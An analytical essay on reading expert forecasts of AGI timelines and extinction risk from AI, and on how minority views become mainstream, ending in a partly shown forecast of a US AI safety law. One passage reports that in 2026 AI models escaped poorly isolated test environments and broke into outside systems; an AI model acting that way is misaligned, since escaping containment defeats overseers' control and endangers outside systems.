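The median forecast in a repeated survey can move 15 years earlier even if everyone who answered twice moved five years later, because the other respondents changed. The best protection is to compare only the people who answered both times. Organisers who can't do that can recruit from the same source each time and reweight the answers to a fixed mix of, say, academics and company staff. Neither step helps if the people who stop replying think differently from similar people who continue. Public statements by prominent researchers are an even poorer guide, because the press reports changes of mind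 but not settled opinions.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to a 2016 survey of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they changed many of the questions, including the definition of the main milestone. Much of their data therefore can't be compared with the original results.

Survey answers can depend heavily on how the survey defines AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Someone who compared those answers with an older survey about machines that beat people at every task might conclude that expected timelines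 had shortened sharply, when the main change was the definition.

The last check is whether the forecasts are about the same event, since differences here are easy to overlook. Inventing a system that could do every job is a different event from employers adopting it. An "extremely bad" outcome might or might not include extinction. Asking whether AGI will exist in some year is also different from asking whether most members of a panel will agree that it does.

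### Researchers' dates from 2012 to 2024

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025 online edition). They invited 549 people and 170 replied, a response rate of 31%. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answer was 2040.

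The overall median of 2040 depended heavily on who was invited. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, also had a median of 2040. The median was 2050 for the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 2050 for 26 members of a Greek AI association, and 2048 for 43 people from a conference on the philosophy of AI. The four medians average 2047 when each group counts equally.

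AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began a longer series of surveys in 2016. Its team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which the team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts also uses the phrase "high-level machine intelligence", but defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asks researchers when this will become feasible and, separately, when it will become feasible for machines to fully automate every occupation. For both questions, researchers are to assume that science continues without major disruption.

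*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results of the new survey and the earlier dates for the first question. The table lists the dates by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Researchers analysed | Response rate | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2130s |
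| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2012–13 and 2016 surveys aren't directly comparable because they asked different people about different milestones. The first asked when machines would do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the second survey's, which was doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Because both surveys used the same name for their milestone, it is easy to misread the 21-year gap between their dates as experts pushing their forecast back.

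Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are much safer, because its questions have stayed almost identical. But between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task came forward by two years, while the forecast date for every occupation moved more than two decades later. Both dates then came forward sharply in 2023 and again in 2024, so the recent shift doesn't depend on the choice of question.

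The gap between the two dates is puzzling. A machine that outperforms people at every task could also do every task in any occupation, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, yet researchers in the latest survey put it 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Slow adoption shouldn't explain it, because both questions are about feasibility. Researchers evidently don't have one firm date that they would give in answer to any sensible question, so the direction of the trend deserves more trust than the year 2042.

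The answer format also affects forecasts. Some respondents name the years by which the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, which tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team keeps using both formats because answers in earlier surveys depended on which one respondents were given. Using both makes the forecast date from any one survey year hard to interpret, but it keeps results comparable between years.

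The group's forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how they fit a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 90%, 40% and 40%. The date by which the group gives AGI an even chance is before 2045 if the analyst uses the mean (57%), but after 2045 if the analyst uses the median (40%). To measure how far that date moved between two surveys, an analyst therefore has to process both in the same way.

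### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

The largest shift in the series, from 2059 to 2047, coincided with a change in who was invited. In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, but in 2023 it invited authors from six publication venues. The new venues could have brought in people who already expected AGI sooner. A change of venues can't explain the next shift, from 2047 to 2042, because the team used the same six both times. For the 2024 survey, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

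Nine in ten invitees did not respond, so those who did could be unusual. AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying respondents, writing to every author whose address it can find, and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. For the 2023 survey, the team also looked up non-respondents. Women had responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at about 84%. The second group expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others, so a more representative sample would probably have given an earlier date.

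These checks cover traits that a researcher can look up, so they can't show whether people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the largest survey in the series, but a large sample doesn't remove this bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio notes a likely bias in the other direction, because staff at the leading AI companies now publish less often at the venues where the team recruits.

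A constant bias would distort every date but leave the trend intact. The bias may have changed, however, because the response rate fell by half between 2016 and 2024 and companies published less over the same period. Even so, only a very large change in who replied could produce a shift of 19 years without anyone's view changing. The timing also suggests that views changed, since researchers answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and again in October 2023.

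The latest figures also reflect older opinions than their publication date suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that on another of the survey's questions, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, the month the survey appeared, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. The 2042 figure should therefore not be taken as what researchers thought in the autumn of 2026.

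### Whether answers on extinction moved too

Experts' answers on extinction risk hardly changed while their forecast dates for AI were moving earlier fastest. AI Impacts reports a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Between those surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 14 years earlier.

Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential catastrophe. According to Portfolio, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean in 2024 was 18.3%.

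The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The difference arises because many people give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small change in the middle of the group can move the median from one to the other. When the survey team pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If 2% of all respondents had answered 5% rather than 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

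Sampling could account for part of the rise as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 researchers, whose figures match the 2023 results. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. If half of the 1,489 respondents in 2024 saw the same version of the question and their answers varied as much, chance would typically move the difference between the two means by about one percentage point. The observed rise of 2.1 points is about twice that, so it probably reflects a modest increase in concern.

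Forecasts of when AGI will arrive and estimates of its risk need not move together. The risk question sets no deadline, so a person can expect AGI ten years earlier without changing their estimate of the eventual chance of disaster. Someone who believes that safety research needs those ten years would raise their estimate. Support for much slower development grew slightly, from 5% of researchers in 2023 to 9% in 2024, while about a third still wanted development to go faster.

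Researchers can seem much less worried when a survey asks a different question. Portfolio reports that in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the median of 10%, because a person may think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. If a newspaper printed the 10% one year and the 3% the next, the difference wouldn't show that opinion had changed, because the figures answer different questions.

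Müller and Bostrom's results are no better as a starting point for the trend. Their respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an extremely bad outcome (existential catastrophe) if high-level machine intelligence came to exist. Attendees at AGI conferences gave many of the high answers, while the most-cited authors averaged 8%. Both figures are means rather than medians. Comparing the 18% with AI Impacts' 5% from 2016 would therefore suggest a large fall in concern that may not have happened.

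### People asked twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to passing all four checks, because the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people. The institute started the panel in June 2025 with about 340 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. This was the first wave to repeat a question from the opening wave in the summer of 2025.

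Panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for that person.

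| Group, people who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover 264 people, whose views really did move on average, though not far. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, meaning they became much more impressed with AI's prospects, and 11% moved down by more than a level. The averages don't show most of this movement. Some of it may be noise, since people who fill in ten probabilities will rarely give the same ones nine months later.

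Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". Among the experts who answered twice, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Around a third of the original experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison, and these figures don't show whether their views moved in the same way.

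This is evidence about expected impact rather than timelines, despite the title of the institute's post. The panelists gave dates for AGI in the eighth wave, but the institute doesn't describe that question as a repeat of an earlier one. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

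The gap between that 2050 date and the 2042 date from AI Impacts does not show that experts have become more cautious since 2024. The 2050 forecast came from different people, used a different definition, and concerned agreement among panelists. It also assumes that this agreement will come this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it won't. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date for an even chance is closer to 2057.

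The panel's indirect questions had caused a mistake before. In its first report, the institute wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it, so the answer is not the probability that the scenario will happen. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out in November 2025. The AGI question avoids the problem because panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

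Even a careful survey's forecasts of near-term progress can quickly go out of date. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Later waves that repeat the question will show whether panelists respond to such results by changing their long-range forecasts or only their short-range ones.

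### Forecasters who revised in both directions

A few forecasters revise their dates in public, so readers can follow individuals rather than groups. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, a year later than the scenario's title. By November 2025 he was saying that AGI would come around 2030, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. In an April 2026 update, the group moved its dates earlier.

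Todd estimates, citing the group's own assessment, that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and counts the scenario among the more accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario followed the course of events the group considered most likely, which came earlier than the group's median date. A reader who took 2027 as the median would therefore have overestimated how much later the group's median moved during 2025.

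On the forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, the median date for the first general AI system moved later over roughly the same period, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 by late July 2026. The definition is demanding because, among other requirements, the system must assemble a model car from its instructions. The group of forecasters keeps changing as people join and leave, and some forget to update their old forecasts.

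A median date can also move later even if nobody has changed their view of AI. At the end of 2024, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Suppose it put 12% of the total probability on the first 19 months. Once those months pass without AGI, 88% remains, and the new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 12% + 44% = 56%. Since the forecast rises by around six percentage points a year, that date is about a year after the original median. The passage of time could therefore explain much of the shift.

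The same arithmetic makes the AI Impacts trend more striking. A researcher who held the same forecast throughout would have given a slightly later date in each survey, but the combined date moved earlier every time.

### The claim that AGI is always 15 to 25 years away

Sceptics of these dates commonly reply that experts have predicted AGI within about 20 years ever since the field began. If so, the latest dates are weak evidence that AGI is near. The usual source for this claim is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions going back to the middle of the twentieth century. Predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common among both experts and non-experts, and a little over a third of all predictions fell in roughly that range.

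"Always" is wrong even for the original data, since most of the predictions fell outside the range. The sample also includes only people who chose to publish a date. Someone who expects AGI in 200 years has little reason to write an article about it, so published predictions will tend to give earlier dates than researchers in general would. AI Impacts avoids this bias by writing to everyone it can find from a list of venues, whether or not they have made a prediction.

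If researchers always placed AGI at a fixed distance, as claimed, the forecast date would have moved one year later every year, from 2061 in 2016 to 2069 in 2024. Instead it moved to 2042, and the distance shrank from 45 years to 18. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put their easier milestone about 27 years away. The old pattern doesn't fit the distances in the earlier answers or the direction in which the answers moved.

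The idea that people tend to place AGI at a certain distance in the future fits the latest surveys rather well. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put AGI 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024, and in 2026 the experts on the panel put it 24 years away, assuming that it comes this century. Researchers may now have reached the customary distance and may stay there. The next AI Impacts survey can help show whether they have. If researchers answering in 2027 give a date near 2045, the sceptics will have a stronger case than they do now. A date before 2040 would mean that the distance had kept shrinking and fallen below the traditional range.

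### Familiarity with safety arguments

Surveys of dates and probabilities don't explain why some researchers are more concerned than others. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of AI safety ideas and their reactions to AI safety arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

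In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any objective, which underlies Carlsmith's argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

Field surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether learning the arguments makes people more concerned. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and those who find the subject silly stop reading early. Either pattern would produce the same correlation between knowing the arguments and being concerned. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their views after long exposure to the arguments, so it may be wrong to conclude that learning them raises concern.

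In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. So people who have thought little about the subject are not uniformly dismissive of the risk. However, a median that falls on a round number can hide differences between groups, and having thought about an issue is not the same as knowing its technical vocabulary. To find out how familiarity affects experts' opinions, researchers could teach the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and then survey everyone again some months later.

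## Estimating whether a minority view will become mainstream

A foundation deciding what research to fund, or a company guessing at future laws, may want to know whether an unusual view about AI will be mainstream in five years. The answer depends on what "mainstream" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that a professor or a senator can defend the view in public without losing standing, even if most colleagues disagree. It can also mean that most experts believe the view, or that governments act on it. A view can be mainstream in one sense but not another. Economists have agreed for generations that tariffs usually make a country poorer, but governments still impose them.

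A forecast has to specify one of these meanings, a measure and a date. Respectability might be measured by how many of a field's 20 most-cited researchers have signed a public statement of the view. Belief might be measured by the share of survey respondents who agree with a fixed statement, and government action by whether a law is in force. "People will take AI risk seriously" is too vague to be right or wrong. A checkable version would be "By the end of 2028, a majority of AI researchers in a named survey will put the risk of extinction at 20% or more."

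### Claims that won and claims that lost

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once fitted together and since drifted apart. Most geologists did not accept this until about 1967. Doctors were quicker to accept that bacteria can cause ulcers. In 1983, when most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid, two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, reported a bacterium in patients' stomachs. By 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health was recommending antibiotics.

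| Minority claim | Proposed | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents drift | 1912 | Most geologists accepted it by about 1967 | 55 |
| A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers | 1983 | US expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994 | 11 |
| Water has a second, denser liquid form ("polywater") | early 1960s | Its main proponent conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results | about 11 |
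| Nuclear fusion can occur in a jar at room temperature ("cold fusion") | 1989 | US government reviews in 1989 and 2004 were unpersuaded | 37 so far, not accepted |

These durations depend on how acceptance is measured. The ulcer claim took 22 years instead of 11 if it became mainstream only when Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005. The durations also depend on whose opinion counts. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the science-education group NCSE, describes American geologists as the most hostile to continental drift and Europeans as less so, so a poll of European geologists would probably have given an earlier date.

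The top two rows give a forecaster some idea of how long a minority view takes to become accepted, if it ever does, but not of how often that happens. Books about scientific rebels include Wegener and Marshall because their views were eventually accepted, so a list drawn from such books omits most of the dissenting claims that failed. If 20 dissenting claims from some period succeeded, the base rate of success would be 50% with 20 failures and 2% with 980, but the list of successes would be the same. Adding famous failures such as cold fusion and polywater corrects only part of this bias, because most failures are obscure.

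Experts reject every minority claim at first, or it wouldn't be a minority claim. Their rejection is equally likely whether the claim later succeeds or fails, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Pointing out that experts once laughed at Wegener too therefore doesn't make a minority claim more likely to succeed.

A base rate for minority views has to come from a source compiled before anyone knew which views would succeed. A researcher might take all the review articles that one field published in 1960, list every claim that at least three authors defended and most of the field rejected, and follow each claim for 30 years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the list has 200 claims, of which the field accepted 12, rejected 150 and left 38 open. The base rate is then 6%, or 25% if the field eventually accepts every open claim. The researcher would need to define acceptance beforehand, since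 otherwise it is tempting to count a claim as vindicated when the field accepted only a milder version.

Even a good sample of this kind would be a poor match for concern about AI. Most scientific disputes are about whether something is true, but the dispute over extinction from AI is mainly about how probable it is. Someone can raise their estimate from 1% to 10% without joining the other side. It therefore helps to look at what causes opinions to change.

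### New evidence

The decisive evidence for continental drift came from the sea floor in the 1960s, when plate tectonics also gave a satisfying explanation of how continents could move. In *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019), a scientist who took part recalls that he and his colleagues adopted the theory more because it explained their measurements so well than out of a search for truth as such.

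Earlier evidence was good but had persuaded few people. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they form, and the records from Europe and North America differed consistently, in a way that could be explained if the two had once been a single continent. This evidence converted the geophysicist Keith Runcorn, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*. But most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to judge it, and the specialists were divided, which gave everyone else a reason to wait. According to NCSE, American geologists were also indifferent because few of them studied the Southern Hemisphere, where continental drift solved the most puzzles.

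New evidence is the mechanism that applies best to expert belief about AI, but it has the same limitation that Runcorn's colleagues faced. Researchers can all see that a model has solved a problem it couldn't solve last year. They can't measure whether AI will escape human control in a comparable way, and the closest substitute, a record of smaller accidents, can be interpreted in more than one way. During 2026, AI models got out of poorly isolated test environments and broke into outside systems. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded with an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he thinks the incidents mainly reflect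 engineering failures rather than existential risk.

If LeCun would expect such failures whether or not AI threatens humanity, they have a likelihood ratio near 1 for him, and more of them will not change his mind. A forecaster should therefore expect new systems to change opinion about timelines faster than opinion about extinction, as happened in the surveys between 2016 and 2023.

### New people

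The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. The study identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It used an algorithm that groups articles by content to map the 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked, and compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who survived.

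After a scientist died, the number of articles by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. Most of the additional articles were by people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These articles seldom cited the dead scientist, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited.

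The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone of that stature. Leading scientists don't seem to have kept rivals out by controlling money and journals, since only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review federal grants in their last five years, and only three had edited journals.

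This is good evidence about who publishes where but weak evidence about what scientists believe, because the researchers counted articles and did not ask anyone what they thought. The newcomers also mostly added new ideas to their subfields and did not overturn the accepted ones. For real scientific revolutions, the paper cites three earlier tests that gave little support to the idea that established scientists convert more slowly than novices. Geologists accepted continental drift within a few years of the sea-floor evidence, much too quickly for the deaths of older geologists to explain the change. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as those that depend on very large teams and expensive equipment, as research on the most advanced AI now does.

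Growth also changes who makes up the AI field. If the number of researchers rises by 11% a year, roughly the rate at which AI papers increased over two decades, the field grows 2.8-fold in ten years. Even if nobody leaves, only about 35% of its members at the end were there at the start. Newcomers can therefore change the average opinion a great deal without any existing researcher dying or changing their mind, though a forecaster can't tell from growth alone which way they will lean. AI's leading figures also aren't united against the newcomers, since two of the three 2018 Turing Award winners are prominent advocates of the worried view.

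### Committed minorities

A more popular idea is that a view spreads to everyone once a quarter of a group firmly holds it. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, each person was paired at random with another member, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, yet each group soon settled on a single name.

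The researchers then added confederates who always typed a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other participants switched, and in some groups all of them did. One group where the new name failed to spread had only one fewer confederate than a group where it succeeded.

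In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, a quarter can be enough, even though three partners in four still use the old name, because people remember only about 12 recent rounds and choose the name that would have earned the most in them. If 15% of partners use the new name, a person will have met it in most of the last 12 rounds only about 0.07% of the time. If 25% use it, the figure is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times higher. Each person who switches then makes the new name a little more common for everyone else, and above the threshold people switch faster than they switch back. Longer memories raise the threshold, because the new name is less likely to make up most of a longer run of rounds.

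The researchers said they would not expect a 25% threshold to hold everywhere. Earlier theories and case studies had put the threshold between 10% and 40%. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler add in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that historical records of sudden social change do not show which models could have predicted it. They consider this a problem because it is hard to know at a given time whether a norm still reflects what people think. So they tested one widely used type of model in a large laboratory experiment.

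The experiment is a poor guide to expert belief because the names for the face had no right answer, and participants earned money only by agreeing. A researcher who estimates the chance of extinction is trying to describe the world, and a colleague's insistence is at best indirect evidence about it. Respectability is much more like the naming game, because whether a scientist can mention extinction at a conference without embarrassment depends on what the other scientists there will tolerate, and a determined minority can change that. So finding that a few percent or a quarter of AI researchers feel strongly about extinction would be some evidence about which topics are acceptable, but very little about what the median researcher will believe.

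### Concern about extinction from AI since 2014

Before 2015, most of the public concern about extinction from AI came from a small number of writers and philosophers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider audience in 2014. An open letter in January 2015 gathered thousands of signatures, but it asked in mild terms for research to keep AI beneficial. That year Andrew Ng, a leading researcher, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yet two or three years earlier, the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given an average probability of 8% to an extremely bad outcome. Many researchers apparently took the possibility more seriously in a questionnaire than public discussion suggested, which is the situation Andreoni and colleagues describe.

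The public conversation changed in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton left Google in May and began to warn about the technology he had helped create. At the end of that month, he, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

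Warnings became more urgent in 2026. Employees issued a letter in July. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September, after an Anthropic researcher had warned of human extinction, other well-known figures backed him, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that such endorsements from executives intensified the debate over how plausible doomsday scenarios are.

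President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the AI industry, which he regards as vital to international competition and the stock market. At the end of September he and six technology executives signed an accord, still nonbinding, that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press calls his preferred approach "self-policing" in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). According to a Semafor report quoted by Political Wire in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), his AI task force and the companies set deadlines on December 3 for the accord's four main goals, and the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

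Concern about extinction from AI has clearly become respectable. It had probably become so by the end of May 2023, when the heads of the leading laboratories and two of the field's most honoured scientists signed the statement. LeCun's dissent doesn't count against this, because a view can be respectable and still be disputed.

Whether most experts hold a view about AI risk depends on the exact claim. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so a slim majority considered the risk substantial. Only a minority could have thought such a disaster was probable, because an average answer of about 18% means that at most 37% of respondents gave it a 50% chance or more.

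Governments have only partly acted. The European Union has a binding AI Act, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, though the 400 scientists presumably disagree. Several American states also have laws, but the US federal government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, has a voluntary accord.

Public opinion is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters also passed more than 40 local or state ballot measures to restrict data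 centers, so concern about electricity bills may explain many of their answers.

### Commercial interest and social pressure

Some critics think the shift has less to do with evidence than with money. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, and strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. In 2023, Ng said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The terms of the accord fit this view fairly well. Executives who had spoken of catastrophe signed a document without penalties, and the Associated Press says it is unclear how much oversight they would accept.

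Social pressure could also have helped the view spread. Once Hinton and Bengio had signed, researchers who shared their worry risked less by saying so, and those who didn't may have found it easier to keep quiet. Many of the people who issue warnings work for the same few companies, so their signatures may not reflect independent judgments.

One reply is that some of the people giving these warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley are academics, and Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom's book was published more than a year before OpenAI was founded. The companies' commercial incentives are also mixed, because a firm that asks for slower development is asking for slower growth in its own sales, and warning that its product could kill people may put off investors.

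Each side is right about a different meaning of "mainstream". Executives' statements brought the subject into newspapers and congressional hearings, and commercial motives may well have influenced what they said and when. Those motives explain much less of the survey results, because thousands of researchers answered privately and the median was already 5% in 2016. A vote in Congress on a binding law would be a better test of the executives' motives. Executives who asked for restraint because it helped their business would probably support rules that mainly burden their rivals and oppose rules that would delay their own next model.

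### A worked forecast

The next shift to forecast is from a voluntary accord to a binding one. Stated precisely, the event is that between January 3, 2027 and January 3, 2029, the term of the next Congress, a federal law is enacted that

- requires developers of the most capable AI models to let assessors from outside the company examine them for catastrophic risks;
- names loss of human control, or an equivalent, among those risks;
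- penalises developers who refuse.

Executive orders, state laws and laws that only require companies to report incidents do not count. The second condition matters because Congress has many other reasons to regulate AI, including a scandal over chip exports and the cost of electricity. A law passed for those reasons would not show that Congress had acted on fears of extinction.

The outside view has little data to draw on. Two Congresses have sat since the beginning of 2023, and neither has passed such a law, assuming the present one doesn't do so in its last weeks. Davidson's formula can turn this record into a probability if each Congress counts as one trial. Suppose that a Congress newly alerted to a technology would impose this kind of duty one time in ten. After two failures, the chance for the next Congress is 1/(10 + 2), or about 8%. A starting value of one in two would give 25%.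 The one-in-ten starting value is a judgment, and two failures are very little evidence for or against it.

For the inside view, the forecaster can follow a bill through Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them there. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

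There are reasons to expect some Republican votes. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks. But bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan may take her revised FRONTIER Act forward without its Republican co-author. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes, which is one reason *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, in the National Law Review, describes gridlock as a real possibility.

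A veto might not stop the requirement, because Congress could attach it to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within about ten days.

A grave incident would make all these steps more likely to succeed, so the estimate has to treat the cases with and without one separately. An incident counts as grave if AI kills people or shuts down essential services in the United States. The incidents of 2026 did neither. Each figure below the first row assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

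| Assumption | No grave incident | Grave incident |
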